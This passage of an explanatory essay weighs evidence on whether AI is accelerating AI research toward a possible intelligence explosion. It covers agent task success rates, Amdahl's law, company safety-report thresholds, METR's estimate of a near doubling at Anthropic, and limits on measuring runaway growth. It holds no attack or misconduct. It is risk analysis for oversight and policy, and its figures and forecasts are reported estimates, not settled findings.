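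The data also show how human researchers used computing power before AI did much of the work, and AIs might use it differently. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, the same hardware can run 1,000 experiments instead of one. Whitfill and Wu note that this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion as long as the ratio of full size to test size stays fixed. An AI that kept getting better at learning from small experiments would raise that ratio, which could keep a shortage of hardware from stopping an explosion.

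Learning a lot from a small experiment is part of what researchers mean by good judgement. People currently seem better at this than AI, but a statistical method that no researcher could understand would work just as well if its predictions were right.

AI labour also uses computing power, so a chip that runs an agent can't run an experiment at the same time. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. A company that automates its research has to divide its hardware between agents and experiments.

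### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how coding agents are speeding up the company's research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October the agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

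Amdahl's law shows why success rates are a poor guide to speed. Suppose, generously, that agents complete their successful tasks instantly and lose no time on failures. The overall speed-up would then be 1.3 at a 23% success rate, 1.9 at 46%, and 12.5 at 92%. Steady progress on tasks could therefore speed up research only a little for a long time and then a great deal, so a low speed-up today is weak evidence that it will stay low.

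The average also hides large differences between tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. If a project consisted of equal amounts of each, completing the successful tasks instantly would make it about 2.1 times as fast. Monitoring alone would go almost five times as fast. The weak spot here is a demanding kind of engineering rather than taste or insight, so the ability that holds research back need not be one that people think of as distinctively human. Companies may also find engineering easier to train than taste or insight, because they can test whether code works.

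These figures don't measure the speed of research as a whole. Researchers decide which tasks to hand over, and presumably avoid those they expect an agent to fail. The Rundown AI points out that similar, earlier figures OpenAI published in September left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and that people had stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had more computing power by then, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from agents.

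The effort behind an explosion is also partly a choice. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that when OpenAI released its September figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

### No speed-up at Google, a doubling at Anthropic

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on the model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Google lists its danger levels for both automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

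By contrast, in an interview published a few weeks later, on 29 November, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term broadly, to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

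Both statements can be true. In the growth model, a team of fixed size slows down as ideas get harder to find. If AI supplies just enough extra labour to make up for this, progress continues at the old rate. A company would then see no acceleration, even though its progress would slow without AI. Google's finding therefore counts against the idea that AI's contribution had already entered runaway growth there by October, but it doesn't show that the contribution is small.

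But Kavukcuoglu's statement is an impression, and people can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a trial from early 2025 in which software developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI tools, although they thought the tools were making them faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

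The best outside measurement comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4.

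METR's staff guess that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. To support this, they had to separate the effects of better research from those of bigger budgets. One way to compare the two is effective compute, which *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines as how much more computing power the old methods would have needed to match the new model. If a company doubles its computing power and also finds methods that need only half as much, effective compute rises fourfold. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

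Most of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which suit a fast search with a reliable test. AI may be improving more slowly at the kind of judgement that could be a bottleneck in research.

### What a doubling can show

Whether the figure is above or below 2 matters in practice to Anthropic, whose safety policy defines a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra explains that the threshold is reached when AI makes overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&amp;D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's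 July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true value could be on either side of 2.

Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the research work by much more than a factor of 2. Linch reasons that AI speeds up only the research work, the easiest ideas are found first, and all experiments share the same limited hardware. The growth model gives the same result if λ is well below 1. When λ is 0.5, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as much research labour.

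But this argument also implies that a runaway explosion is less likely. If λ is 0.5, growth accelerates only if β is below 0.5. Steeper diminishing returns make AI's contribution so far more impressive, but they also make it harder for further contributions to compound.

We can't tell from one doubling of speed whether an explosion will follow. An explosion requires the speed to keep rising because the AI keeps improving, and a single rise could also be a step from one steady pace to another. The measurements are too noisy to distinguish these cases early. Suppose λ is 1 and A has doubled once from the same start. A then grows only 1.3 times as fast when β is 0.8 as when β is 1.2. The top of METR's interval is nearly 1.9 times the bottom, so even if its index measured A directly, A would have to double more than twice before the gap was as wide as the uncertainty.

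Ord argues more generally that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on the whole future relationship between an AI's ability and its rate of improvement. Suppose a measure of intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, growth would be extraordinarily fast but the measure would still be finite on every date, even though the first three figures look like the start of a curve that reaches infinity by some date.

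The same progress can look explosive on one measure and steady on another, and a measure can also leave out important abilities. METR publishes a time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a given reliability. Ord observes that this could rise to infinity if an AI stopped making mistakes on a narrow range of computer tasks, even if the AI still could not learn from a few examples, keep learning after training, or have original ideas.

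For these reasons, Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times. Shorter rounds would be a warning sign that an index of capabilities could miss. If the rounds stopped getting shorter while people were still choosing the experiments, that would be some evidence that human judgement was the bottleneck. If this happened after AIs had taken over that job too, the cause would more likely be hardware or model training time.
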